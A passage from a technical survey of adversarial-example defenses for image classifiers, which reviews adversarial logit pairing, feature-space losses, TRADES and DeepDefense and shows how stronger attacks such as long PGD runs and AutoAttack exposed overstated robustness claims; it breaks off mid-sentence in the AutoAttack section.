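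Summers and Dinneen trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with and without pairing. Pairing cut the variance of the logits on clean test images from 8.31 to 4.02. Replacing pairing with logit squeezing, on top of adversarial training, gave slightly more than half of ALP's improvement under a 10-step attack. Adding squeezing to ALP lowered accuracy at every strength they tried, presumably because ALP was already squeezing the logits.

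Small logits alone do not stop PGD, because it uses only the sign of the gradient. Any protection must come from other changes in the network as it learns to produce them. Summers and Dinneen saw such a change with label smoothing, which lowers the correct class's target below 100% and spreads the remainder over the other classes. When they trained a network this way on clean images only, strong smoothing shrank the range of its logits from about 20 to about 1.2. A network with label smoothing kept 41.7% accuracy under 10 steps of PGD and 7.2% under 1,000. They concluded that label smoothing makes adversarial examples much harder to find, but they could not explain how.

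### The ImageNet claim

Kannan and colleagues reported these accuracies on ImageNet under white-box attack, with a limit of 16/255:

| Training method | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.7% |
| Best earlier defense | 1.5% |
| Their own adversarial training on mixed batches | 3.9% |
| ALP | 27.9% |

The network was Inception-v3, a common image classifier of the time, and training it took about six days on 50 graphics processors. A second network, the 101-layer ResNet-101, reached 30.2%. Accuracy on unaltered images was 72%, which "Adversarial Logit Pairing" describes as a slight loss.

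Each figure is the lowest accuracy over a suite of eight attacks, all variants of the same gradient search. They differed in whether they took one step or several, whether they began at a random point, and how they picked the target class. None took more than 10 steps, the same number as the attack used in training. The evaluation therefore could not detect a network that had learned to resist short searches but not long ones. Kannan and colleagues did say that they had no proof of robustness and that someone might develop attacks against their work.

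The comparison with adversarial training was also flawed, because the 3.9% baseline was far below what adversarial training can achieve. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks on adversarial images alone, using 30-step attacks and 128 graphics processors. With the same perturbation limit, their ResNet-101 kept 49.7% accuracy under 10 steps of PGD. The deeper ResNet-152 kept 52.5% under 10 steps and 39.2% under 2,000. Xie and colleagues caution that their networks and code differed from those of Kannan and colleagues in several ways. Even so, much of ALP's apparent sevenfold improvement came from comparing it with a weak baseline.

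### A longer attack

In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked a network that Kannan and colleagues had released with their code. They first raised the number of PGD steps in the released evaluation script from the default of 20 to 100, which alone significantly lowered the network's accuracy. They then wrote their own version of PGD, which ran until the loss stopped changing, for at most 1,000 steps.

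With perturbations limited to 16/255 and a random target class for each image, the attack produced the target class 98.6% of the time, and the network classified 0.6% of the images correctly. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%. The attack needed only more steps, not a new loss function or special treatment of the defense.

Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the loss around individual images. They moved from each image along the sign of the gradient and along a random direction, and recorded the loss at each point. Around some images, the ALP network's loss was lower close to the image and the surface was bumpier than for an ordinary network, so PGD took more steps to succeed. At 16/255, however, both networks ended with roughly 0% accuracy, so the ALP network was no more robust even though attacking it took more steps.

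They had two criticisms of the training objective. In the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues, the network learns only from the worst permitted version of each image, whereas ALP also trains on clean images. Engstrom and colleagues in fact write the ALP loss with the cross-entropy on the clean image only:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda\, D\big(f(\theta,x),\, f(\theta,x+\delta^*)\big)\Big].$$

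Here $D$ is the distance between the logits, and $\delta^*$ is the perturbation found by the attack. This loss differs from the one in the original paper, which also applies the cross-entropy to the adversarial images.

They also criticized the attack used in training. The inner maximization calls for an untargeted attack, but Kannan and colleagues used targeted attacks, which may miss an easier way to cause an error. Kannan and colleagues made this choice because Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had recommended targeted attacks for ImageNet. The critics, who included Athalye, replied that the recommendation applied to evaluating a defense, not to training one.

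### The unreleased models

When Engstrom and colleagues wrote to them, Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result and said the published figures came from different models, which they had not released and were still investigating.

According to *adversarial logit pairing analysis*, the code repository for the attack, the attacked network was a 50-layer ResNet that classified ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, whereas the headline result was for Inception-v3. More importantly, as Mosbach and colleagues point out, the attacked network had trained with the cross-entropy on clean images only, while Kannan and colleagues mainly advocated ALP combined with adversarial training. The 0.6% figure for the attacked network therefore does not refute the 27.9% figure for Inception-v3, which had trained on a different loss.

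Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, avoided the problem by training new networks. They followed the settings in the original paper, including the mixed batches, and obtained a ResNet-101 with 38.1% accuracy under 10 steps of PGD. The published figure was 30.2%, and the difference is possibly due to different attacks. The new network's accuracy fell to 2.1% under 2,000 steps.

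They then changed the settings one at a time to see which mattered. A different learning-rate schedule raised accuracy under a 10-step attack to 50.2%, but accuracy under a 2,000-step attack was 0.8%. Changes to the optimizer, the starting point of the training attack, the number of processors and the depth of the network never raised accuracy under 2,000 steps above 3.3%. Lengthening the training attack from 10 steps to 30 raised it to 23.0%, but accuracy under 10 steps hardly changed, at 48.8%. A 10-step test would therefore have shown almost no difference between a network with some robustness and one with practically none.

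Pairing contributed little to the 23.0%. The same training without the pairing penalty gave 20.9%, and with 10-step training attacks the figures were 3.3% with pairing and 3.2% without. These experiments show that the published method, with the published settings, produces a network whose accuracy falls sharply under a longer attack, but they are not evidence about the particular networks that Kannan and colleagues kept.

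Xie and Yuille also tested whether clean images in training are harmful, as Engstrom and colleagues had suggested. Removing them raised accuracy under a 2,000-step attack from 20.9% to 39.2%. Xie and Yuille traced the harm to batch normalization, which rescales a layer's activations using their mean and variance over a batch of images. Clean and adversarial images have different means and variances, so a shared mean and variance fits neither. When Xie and Yuille computed them separately for the two kinds of image, accuracy was 38.3% even with clean images in training. Adding the pairing penalty to that network lowered accuracy to 35.3%. Engstrom and colleagues had therefore identified a real weakness of mixed batches on ImageNet, although the min-max objective may not have been the reason for it.

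### Results on three datasets

Mosbach and colleagues examined all three methods. Kannan and colleagues had released no networks for clean logit pairing or logit squeezing, so Mosbach and colleagues trained their own, along with several versions of ALP. They also tested a released ALP network trained on full ImageNet and then adapted to Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of the dataset. They searched for the most damaging combination of attack step size and number of steps, then added random restarts.

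The first figure in each table cell is accuracy under a standard PGD attack, with 40 steps on MNIST and 10 on the other datasets. The second is accuracy under their strongest attack, which used 200 steps and 10,000 restarts on MNIST, and 400 steps and 100 restarts on the others. Perturbations were limited to 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on the others, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
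|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 3.9% → 0.4% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% → 4.1% | 2.8% → 0.0% | 12.2% → 0.7% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% → 5.0% | 27.0% → 1.7% | 12.8% → 0.8% |
| ALP, cross-entropy on clean images only | 96.0% → 88.9% | 23.6% → 10.7% | 17.2% → 0.8% |
| Released ALP network | | | 31.8% → 3.6% |
| Half-clean adversarial training | 95.6% → 88.2% | 18.6% → 7.3% | 25.1% → 9.4% |
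| The same with ALP | 97.2% → 89.9% | 21.8% → 10.5% | 26.3% → 13.5% |
| Fully adversarial training | 95.2% → 88.0% | 16.0% → 6.7% | 25.5% → 16.3% |
| The same with ALP | 96.6% → 85.7% | 19.0% → 6.4% | 25.4% → 16.5% |

On Tiny ImageNet, the released ALP network ranks first under the customary attack, six points ahead of fully adversarial training, but falls almost 13 points behind it under the strongest attack. Someone who chose a defense using the customary attack would have picked one of the least robust networks in the comparison. An attack with 400 longer steps from a single start had already reduced the released network's accuracy to 10.0%, so restarts were not the main reason for the drop.

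ALP does much better on MNIST. The version that applies cross-entropy only to clean images kept 88.9% accuracy, about the same as adversarial training, although no term in its loss directly tied the adversarial images to their correct labels. The cross-entropy trained the network to classify the clean images, and the pairing penalty evidently extended this to their adversarial copies, much as Kannan and colleagues had intended. The same recipe kept 10.7% on CIFAR-10 and 0.8% on Tiny ImageNet, so the idea can work on an easy dataset, but a result on MNIST does not reliably predict results on harder ones.

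Whether ALP improves on adversarial training depends on the mix of clean and adversarial images in training. In the half-clean setting, which Kannan and colleagues recommended, it added 1.7 points on MNIST, 3.2 on CIFAR-10 and 4.1 on Tiny ImageNet. With fully adversarial training, the changes were −2.3, −0.3 and +0.2 points. The 0.2-point gain on Tiny ImageNet amounts to two of the 1,000 images evaluated, and it came with a 4.2-point drop in accuracy on unaltered images. Mosbach and colleagues add that even the gains in the half-clean setting may reflect a distorted loss surface rather than real robustness.

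The networks in the table were trained on Tiny ImageNet with targeted attacks, as in the original method. With untargeted training attacks, half-clean adversarial training improved from 9.4% to 17.9%, and its combination with ALP improved from 13.5% to 20.1%. This supports the criticism by Engstrom and colleagues, and changing the attack helped more than adding the pairing penalty. However, untargeted attacks lowered the result of fully adversarial training without pairing from 16.3% to 12.5%. That network had trained poorly in general and classified only 19.6% of unaltered images correctly.

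### Attacks without gradients

A natural way to check for masked gradients is to use an attack that doesn't need gradients. Mosbach and colleagues tried one, SPSA, on the MNIST networks. A single run left the logit squeezing network with 54.1% accuracy and the clean logit pairing network with 44.8%, although the clean logit pairing network's true accuracy under attack was at most 4.1%. On that network, SPSA was even less effective than a single long run of PGD. SPSA avoids the gradient but still climbs the same loss surface in small steps, so it got stuck at the same local maxima.

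A later attack did show that these networks were not robust. *Square Attack* (2019) describes a random search that changes square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help, using only the scores the network returns. With a limit of 20,000 queries per image and no restarts, it reduced the accuracy of the clean logit pairing network to 6.1% and that of the logit squeezing network to 2.6%. PGD with 10,000 restarts had reduced them to 4.1% and 5.0%, but it used up to two million gradient computations per image, 100 times the number of queries. A large change to a patch can probably move the search past a local maximum where an attack that takes small steps would get stuck. Against the logit squeezing network on CIFAR-10, *Square Attack* reports that the random search left 7.2% accuracy, which is worse than the 1.7% left by PGD with 100 restarts.

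### How completely each method failed

Mosbach and colleagues tested their own versions of the clean logit pairing and logit squeezing networks, and found no useful robustness from either method on any dataset or in any setting. Under the strongest PGD attack, neither method kept more than 5% accuracy on any of the three datasets, and on the two harder ones both were within two percentage points of ordinary training.

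ALP's claim on ImageNet failed almost as completely. A released network's accuracy fell to 0.6%, and that of one trained from the published settings fell to 2.1%. When ALP is combined with adversarial training, some robustness remains under every attack anyone has tried, but most of it comes from the adversarial training, and the evidence on what ALP adds is mixed. Summers and Dinneen trained CIFAR-10 networks on adversarial images only and attacked them with perturbations of up to 0.03, about half the limit that Mosbach and colleagues used. Under 1,000 steps of PGD, accuracy was 48.3% with ALP and 45.2% with plain adversarial training. Under SPSA, it was 46.1% with ALP and 45.4% without.

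Summers and Dinneen concluded that ALP probably masks gradients to some extent in a way that PGD cannot detect, but that part of its gain in robustness is real. The evidence for masking is stronger than the evidence for a real gain. The gain that remained under SPSA was 0.7 points, or seven of the 1,000 images tested, and SPSA had badly overestimated the robustness of the MNIST networks.

The penalty did make predictions more stable under ordinary disturbances. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) tested a released Tiny ImageNet network on pictures with gradually changing noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions, none of them chosen by an attacker. After fine-tuning with ALP, the network's predictions flipped 41% less often, although an attacker could still fool it on nearly every image.

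## Defenses that constrained hidden features in image classifiers

Kannan and colleagues suggested extending adversarial logit pairing to intermediate features. Other researchers tried several losses on hidden features around the same time. Most of the robustness they reported also disappeared under stronger attacks, though not always because of gradient masking.

### A denoiser trained on a classifier's features

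*Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) left an ImageNet classifier unchanged and placed a second network, the denoiser, in front of it to remove the adversarial perturbation from the image.

They first trained the denoiser to reproduce the pixels of the clean image. At a limit of 16/255, it reduced the average pixel difference from 0.044 to 0.016, but the classifier's accuracy was 13.8% with the denoiser and 14.4% without it. The small remaining perturbation grew from layer to layer, and at the top of the network the features were almost as far from the clean ones as before. Liao and colleagues therefore moved the loss to the top of the network:

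$$L = \left\| f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x) \right\|_1 .$$

Here $x$ is the clean image, $\hat{x}$ is the denoised version of its adversarial copy, and $f_l$ gives the classifier's activations at layer $l$. One version used the last convolutional layer and another the logits. The logit version closely resembles the pairing penalty, except that training adjusts the denoiser instead of the classifier. At 16/255, accuracy rose to 67.4% with the feature loss and 69.2% with the logit loss, while accuracy on clean images fell by only about half a point.

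The denoised images contained more pixel noise than the adversarial ones. The denoiser had partly learned to add its own perturbation, which moved the classifier back toward the right answer. Liao and colleagues trained it on a fixed set of 210,000 adversarial images. They had computed these in advance on undefended classifiers, using attacks of one to eight steps, so training never included an attack on the denoiser itself.

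A version with the feature loss won a 2017 competition organized by Google Brain, ahead of 106 other teams. The organizers tested each defense against the 156 attacks that the teams had submitted. The winner scored 0.953 and the runner-up scored 0.924.

In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) treated the denoiser and the classifier as a single network and ran ordinary PGD on it. With perturbations limited to 4/255, accuracy fell to 0%, and targeted attacks succeeded every time.

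The denoiser is an ordinary differentiable network with no randomness, and its gradients led to adversarial examples, so this was not gradient masking. Liao and colleagues had missed these examples because they computed their attacks on undefended classifiers. They acknowledged in a footnote that these "white-box" attacks were oblivious ones, which assume an attacker unaware of the defense, but they considered true white-box attacks unlikely in practice. Athalye and Carlini replied that any serious attacker would consider that a defense might be in place, and that even a black-box attacker may know which defense it is.

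### Pushing classes apart

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, started from the idea that small perturbations work because the features of different classes lie close together. They gave each class $j$ a learned center $w_j$ in feature space, called a prototype, and added a *prototype conformity loss* to the cross-entropy:

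$$\mathcal{L}_{PC} = \sum_i \Big\{ \|f_i - w_{y_i}\| - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq y_i}\big(\|f_i - w_j\| + \|w_{y_i} - w_j\|\big)\Big\}.$$

For an image $i$ with features $f_i$ and correct class $y_i$, one of $k$ classes, the first term pulls the features toward the center of class $y_i$. The other terms push the features away from the other classes' centers and push the centers apart.

Mustafa and colleagues point out that a classifier is robust if the margin between classes is more than twice the distance an attacker can move the features. The loss increases the margin, but no term in it measures how far an attacker can move the features. Suppose two centers are 10 units apart and an image's features lie between them, 1 unit from the correct one. The loss is $1 - (9 + 10) = -18$. If the network multiplies all its features and centers by ten, the loss falls to $-180$, but every perturbation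 also moves the features ten times as far, so the network is no more robust. Scaling up the features can therefore lower this loss without limit, much as shrinking the logits can lower the penalty in adversarial logit pairing.

Mustafa and colleagues divided a 110-layer network into five stages and applied the loss at different depths. They trained the resulting networks without adversarial images and attacked them on CIFAR-10 with perturbations limited to 0.03.

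| Stages with the loss | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 74.3% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 81.9% | 8.0% |
| 3 | 88.8% | 10.5% |
| 4 | 90.5% | 11.9% |
| 5 | 91.1% | 13.6% |
| 4 and 5 | 90.6% | 20.7% |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 90.5% | 27.2% |

The loss appeared to work best when applied to several of the deeper stages. Adding PGD-based adversarial training raised the last figure to 46.7%. However, the attack took only ten steps, each a tenth of the limit.

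Croce and Hein tested a released CIFAR-10 network with a reported accuracy of 32.32% at 8/255, and AutoAttack reduced this to 0.28%. The network was probably not the one behind the 46.7% figure, so the result does not directly refute that figure. But it shows that the feature loss can raise accuracy under a weak attack while leaving almost no robustness.

Accuracy under attack depended heavily on the step size. When Croce and Hein ran PGD for 100 iterations with five restarts, accuracy was 17.0% with steps of a tenth of the perturbation limit but 4.4% with steps of twice the limit, which can move a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other. They associate this pattern, in which very long steps work best, with gradient masking.

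Mustafa and colleagues argued that their defense did not mask gradients because multi-step attacks succeeded more often than single-step ones, white-box attacks succeeded more often than black-box ones, and accuracy fell to zero as the perturbation limit grew. These checks can reveal some kinds of masking, but the defense passed all of them and still had almost no robustness in the later test.

Pang and colleagues used a related loss that pulls features toward class centers fixed before training, and they did not train with the cross-entropy. In Croce and Hein's tests, the network had 89.48% accuracy under an attack on the cross-entropy but 0.00% under a targeted attack on differences between logits, so the first attack gave almost no information about the network's robustness.

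Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined the same defense and twelve others in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They circumvented all thirteen, although almost all had already faced some kind of adaptive attack. For Pang and colleagues' defense, they changed both the attack's objective and its optimization method. Against several other defenses, they took an ordinary image from another class and searched for a perturbation that gave the attacked image the same features at some inner layer. A loss that keeps the features of normal images apart does not prevent this if a small perturbation can still move an image's features from one group to another.

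### Searching in feature space

Feature scattering uses features to choose the training images instead of adding a penalty on them. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, wanted to avoid label leaking, which occurs when a perturbation computed from the correct label gives that label away. The network can then learn to read the label from the perturbation and ignore the picture. Their search doesn't use labels:

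$$\{x'_i\} = \arg\max_{x'_i \in B(x_i,\epsilon)} \mathcal{D}\big(\{f(x_i)\},\{f(x'_i)\}\big), \qquad \min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n L(\theta, x'_i, y_i).$$

The features $f$ are the network's outputs just before the softmax. The distance $\mathcal{D}$ is the smallest total penalty for matching the clean images in a batch with the perturbed ones, where the penalty for each match depends on the angle between the two feature vectors. The search takes a single step from a random starting point to make this distance large. Training then minimizes the ordinary cross-entropy on the resulting images.

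On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Zhang and Wang reported 70.5% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD and 68.6% under 100 steps, compared with about 45% for adversarial training. A 100-step attack on the difference between logits left 60.6%, eight points lower than the 100-step attack on the cross-entropy, so the measured robustness depended on which loss the attack used.

One of their control experiments also looks suspicious in hindsight. They replaced the search with random perturbations and kept everything else the same, including strong label smoothing. This network had 29.9% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD and 18.3% under 100, while a normally trained network had 0%. Random noise is a poor substitute for adversarial training, so part of the apparent robustness probably came from something that hindered the attack. Label smoothing is a plausible cause, since Summers and Dinneen had found that it makes adversarial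 examples harder to find.

AutoAttack reduced the feature scattering network's accuracy to 36.64%. Most of the reduction came from a better objective. Croce and Hein's attack on the ratio of logit differences left accuracy at 49.0% when untargeted and 37.3% when targeted at nine wrong classes in turn. Increasing the number of steps from 20 to 100 had made little difference for this network, although more steps had been enough to expose the weakness of the released ALP network.

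Some robustness remained, but less than the 44.04% that an adversarially trained network achieved in the same tests. One possible reason is that the network trained on unusual images rather than the ones most likely to cause errors. A perturbation can change the features a great deal without bringing the image closer to a wrong class, while a smaller change in another direction can cause an error.

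### What TRADES does differently

TRADES also compares the network's output on a clean image with its output on an altered copy, but it lost little of its reported robustness. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, began by splitting the robust error, the share of images that an attacker can get misclassified, into two parts:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}} .$$

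The natural error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$ is the share that the network misclassifies without any attack. The boundary error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share that it classifies correctly but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for a permitted change to cross it. For two classes, where the sign of a single score $f(x)$ determines the prediction and $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, the training objective is

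$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\Big\{\phi\big(f(x)\,y\big) + \max_{x' \in B(x,\epsilon)} \phi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big)\Big\}.$$

The function $\phi$ is a loss that is at least 1 when its argument is zero or negative. If some permitted $x'$ changes the prediction, $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ have opposite signs, so the second term is at least 1. The average of that term is therefore an upper bound on the boundary error, provided the search finds the true maximum. The ALP penalty gives no such bound, because two pairs of logits can be close together and still favor different classes.

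For more than two classes, the second term becomes a KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes TRADES as running a few steps of projected gradient ascent on this divergence to find the altered image, then training the network to reduce the same divergence. ALP instead uses the cross-entropy to find the altered image, but penalizes the distance between its logits and those of the clean image. Other permitted images may have logits much farther from the clean ones, and the penalty doesn't apply to them.

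The divergence does not rule out ALP's shortcut. For clean logits of 4 and 1 and adversarial logits of 1 and 3, the divergence is 2.33. Dividing all the logits by ten reduces it to 0.03, although the network still misclassifies the adversarial copy. TRADES also depends on the quality of its inner search, which uses few steps. The better match between the search and the penalty is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for its success. Mosbach and colleagues' results with ALP fit this explanation, since switching to untargeted training attacks improved the combination of ALP and half-clean adversarial training.

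Zhang and colleagues reported about 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions. The guided denoiser had also won a competition, so winning one does not distinguish the defenses that held up from those that failed. In the table, Croce and Hein's results for TRADES use a limit of 0.031, almost the same as the 8/255 used for the others. The third column gives accuracy under an attack on the cross-entropy alone.

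| Defense on CIFAR-10 | Reported | Cross-entropy attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype conformity loss | 32.3% | 8.2% | 0.3% |
| Fixed class centers | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% |
| Fixed class centers with adversarial training | 55.0% | 57.1% | 43.5% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 64.4% | 36.6% |
| Metric learning with adversarial training | 50.0% | 49.7% | 47.4% |
| TRADES | 56.4% | 55.3% | 53.1% |
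| Adversarial training | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.0% |

The choice of attack matters little for TRADES and plain adversarial training. Step size also matters little for TRADES, with PGD leaving between 55.2% and 56.2% accuracy at all three sizes that Croce and Hein tried. But tests can still overestimate the robustness of networks trained with TRADES. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) examines such cases, along with unstable training.

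The metric learning defense from Mao and colleagues shows that a network trained with a loss on its features can still be robust. Like the prototype loss, it trains distances between feature vectors, but it combines this with adversarial training. It lost less than three points under AutoAttack, and its final accuracy was about three points above that of the adversarially trained network. Fixed class centers had no robustness on their own, and combining them with adversarial training gave slightly lower accuracy than adversarial training alone. The networks differ in size and training, so differences of a few points are weak evidence about the losses themselves. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defenses, when combined with adversarial training, were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training did not reliably find adversarial examples for the new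 network.

Even the defenses that withstood testing in 2020 lost much of their accuracy under attack. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, the most robust CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein tested, which was trained with additional data, fell from 89.7% accuracy on clean images to 59.5% under AutoAttack. On ImageNet, an adversarially trained 50-layer network fell from 63.4% to 27.6% at the smaller limit of 4/255.

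### Aligning gradients with features

Researchers still propose defenses of this kind. Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2025), in *DeepDefense*, add a penalty at several layers that depends on both the features $F_i$ and the gradient of the loss with respect to them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \sum_i \beta_i\left(1 - \frac{\langle \nabla_{F_i}\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}},\, F_i\rangle}{\|\nabla_{F_i}\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}\|\,\|F_i\|}\right).$$

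The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the features. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, so training rotates the gradient toward the features. When they align, a small change at right angles to the features leaves the loss unchanged to a first approximation. Changes along the features mostly strengthen or weaken the existing signal, which Lin and colleagues expect to do little harm.

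The argument covers only the slope at the image. The loss can still curve upward a short distance away, and computing the penalty involves no search for such points. Changing the direction of the gradient also creates an obvious risk of gradient masking.

The alignment also carries over poorly to new images. In the network with the penalty on its first three layers, the cosine between the gradient and the features was about 0.94 on training images but about 0.54 on test images. At 0.54, the part of the gradient perpendicular to the features is still 84% as long as the full gradient. The theoretical argument therefore cannot explain most of the robustness that Lin and colleagues measured on test images.

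The attacks were tested on small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, counting only images that every compared network classified correctly before the attack. APGD is the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size, and Square is a random search that needs no gradients.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | DeepDefense |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8.3% | 24.6% | 74.6% |
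| APGD | 0.1% | 42.5% | 57.8% |
| Targeted APGD | 0.0% | 28.0% | 19.4% |
| Square | 8.1% | 27.9% | 57.3% |
| AutoAttack | 86.3% | 87.5% | 86.5% |

The AutoAttack results must be faulty. AutoAttack includes a version of APGD, so it cannot leave an undefended network with 86.3% accuracy when APGD alone leaves 0.1%. Without those results, DeepDefense appears to be far more robust than adversarial training under PGD but less robust under targeted APGD. The lowest accuracy for adversarial training under any attack in the comparison was 21.6%, and the lowest for DeepDefense was about two points below that. DeepDefense's results varied by about seven points between training runs, so this difference is too small to rank the two methods.

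DeepDefense does not clearly improve on these 2025 figures for adversarial training, which were measured under the same attacks. The figures come from small networks and a selected set of images, so they do not show how well the best adversarially trained models now perform.

The random search also worked better than PGD against DeepDefense, which is a sign of masked gradients. An attack that changes a single pixel worked about equally well on all of Lin and colleagues' networks, and they concluded that defenses like theirs probably give little protection against attacks that don't use gradients.

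Adding the penalty to more layers raised accuracy under PGD from 73.2% to 74.6%. Under targeted APGD, the most effective attack, accuracy went from 21.5% to 19.4%, a change within the variation between runs. The benefit of constraining more layers, which Mustafa and colleagues had also reported, was thus absent under this attack. None of the attacks was designed for DeepDefense, so its true robustness may be even lower.

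## Tests that separate robustness from a hard search

When an attack finds no adversarial example for an image, either none exists within the perturbation limit or the attack missed it. Researchers have several checks for telling these cases apart. Most compare an attack with one that should, in theory, be weaker. If the theoretically weaker attack does better, the stronger one is failing for some reason besides the network's robustness.

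### More steps, restarts and step sizes

The simplest check is to run PGD for longer. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the attack's success against the number of steps until the curve levels off, then doubling the number of steps to confirm that it stays level. With perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, white-box attacks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though the attack on one defense needed a million. If the gradients are sound, further steps and restarts should lower accuracy by a few points at most.

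A flat accuracy curve can also mean that the attack is stuck. Croce and Hein found that, even on adversarially trained networks, PGD with a fixed step size stops improving after a few iterations, at a lower loss than a better-tuned attack reaches. The problem is worse on saturated networks. If the gradient is exactly zero, each restart tests only its random starting point, so accuracy stays flat however long the attack runs, just as it would for a robust network.

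Running PGD with a range of step sizes can reveal a rough loss surface. When each step is twice the perturbation limit, PGD jumps between corners of the box of allowed perturbations, which Croce and Hein describe as an informed random search. These long steps did much worse than shorter ones on most of their networks, so Croce and Hein suspect gradient masking where the long steps do best. This test can't detect saturation, because no step size helps when the gradient is zero.

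### Larger perturbation limits

Accuracy should fall steadily as the limit on changes to the image grows. With no limit, the attacker can replace the image with a picture of something else, so an attack should succeed every time. If it doesn't, the attack has failed to find adversarial examples that certainly exist.

A larger limit should also never make an attack less successful, since it permits every change that a smaller one does. *Busting the Paper Ballot* reports a violation of this rule on one of its ballot classifiers, where APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD, did not consistently become more successful as the limit grew.

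A network can pass this check and still have masked gradients at 8/255, as the prototype-based defense of Mustafa and colleagues did. Larger changes may carry the attack past a rough region around the image where it gets stuck at the smaller limit.

### Transfer and gradient-free attacks

An attacker who has the model's gradients should do at least as well as one who doesn't. Carlini and colleagues advise checking this image by image, because an average success rate can hide images on which only the attack without gradients succeeds.

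A transfer attack uses adversarial examples computed on another network. If it succeeds more often than a direct attack, as in the substitute experiment of Papernot and colleagues, the target network's gradients are probably masked. If it fails, that is weak evidence of robustness, because the two networks may differ too much for the examples to transfer. Tramèr and colleagues observe that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so such attacks usually can't refute a claim of less than about 50% robust accuracy.

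Gradient-free attacks such as SPSA and Square query the target network directly, and some others need only its predicted label. They do worse than PGD against ordinary adversarially trained networks, as expected. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024) reports that one such network kept 53% accuracy under PGD with estimated gradients and 42% under PGD with true gradients. But gradient-free attacks can also get stuck on the loss surface, as SPSA did on the logit-paired MNIST networks, and randomized defenses often defeat them.

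Random sampling can also reveal masked gradients. According to Athalye and colleagues, trying 100,000 or more random points within the limit should not turn up an adversarial example that a gradient attack missed. Tramèr and colleagues found that a few thousand random perturbations per image pushed an MNIST defense below 50% accuracy, but this was because the defense's scores were themselves random. It sometimes misclassified unaltered images too. The defender could fix this by averaging more samples, so the result was not evidence of masked gradients.

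### Plots of the loss and other attack losses

A plot of the loss around an image can show why an attack fails. If the gradients are sound, the loss should change smoothly and rise toward adversarial examples. Spikes and flat areas are warning signs. A smooth plot is only weak evidence of robustness, because it shows one or two directions in an input space that has 3,072 dimensions for a CIFAR-10 image.

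Changing the attack's loss tests whether cross-entropy was the obstacle. Two sensible losses should give similar accuracy, and a large gap means that at least one attack is failing. The replacement can also make the surface easier to climb. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, maximize

$$L = \max_{j\neq y} p_j(x') - p_y(x') + \lambda\,\|p(x')-p(x)\|^2 ,$$

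where $p$ gives the class probabilities, $x$ is the starting image and $x'$ the altered one. The last term is much like a pairing penalty, except that the attacker tries to increase it. It gives more weight to classes whose probabilities have already moved a long way, which keeps the search from changing direction at every local bump. The weight $\lambda$ falls to zero during the attack, so the final steps optimize only the gap between the classes. On a network trained against a single-step attack, the extra term visibly smoothed the loss surface.

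A new loss can also be wrong for the defense. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. One defense they examined rejects an image if adding noise changes its logits in an unusual way. PGD produces images that the classifier is abnormally confident about, and the defense rejects them, so a better optimizer would not have helped. They instead searched for images whose logits matched those of an ordinary picture from another class, even after adding noise. These images always fooled the classifier, and the detection rate fell from a claimed 71.4% to 0%.

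### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that the result would not depend on how well the evaluator tuned the attack. Its main component, APGD, starts with a step size of twice the perturbation limit. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss. It also halves the step size if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size was not cut at that check. After each cut, the search resumes from the best point so far. The long early steps explore the box of allowed perturbations, and the shorter later steps search for a higher loss in the most promising part of it.

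AutoAttack runs APGD once with the cross-entropy and again with a targeted version of the scale-invariant ratio of logit differences:

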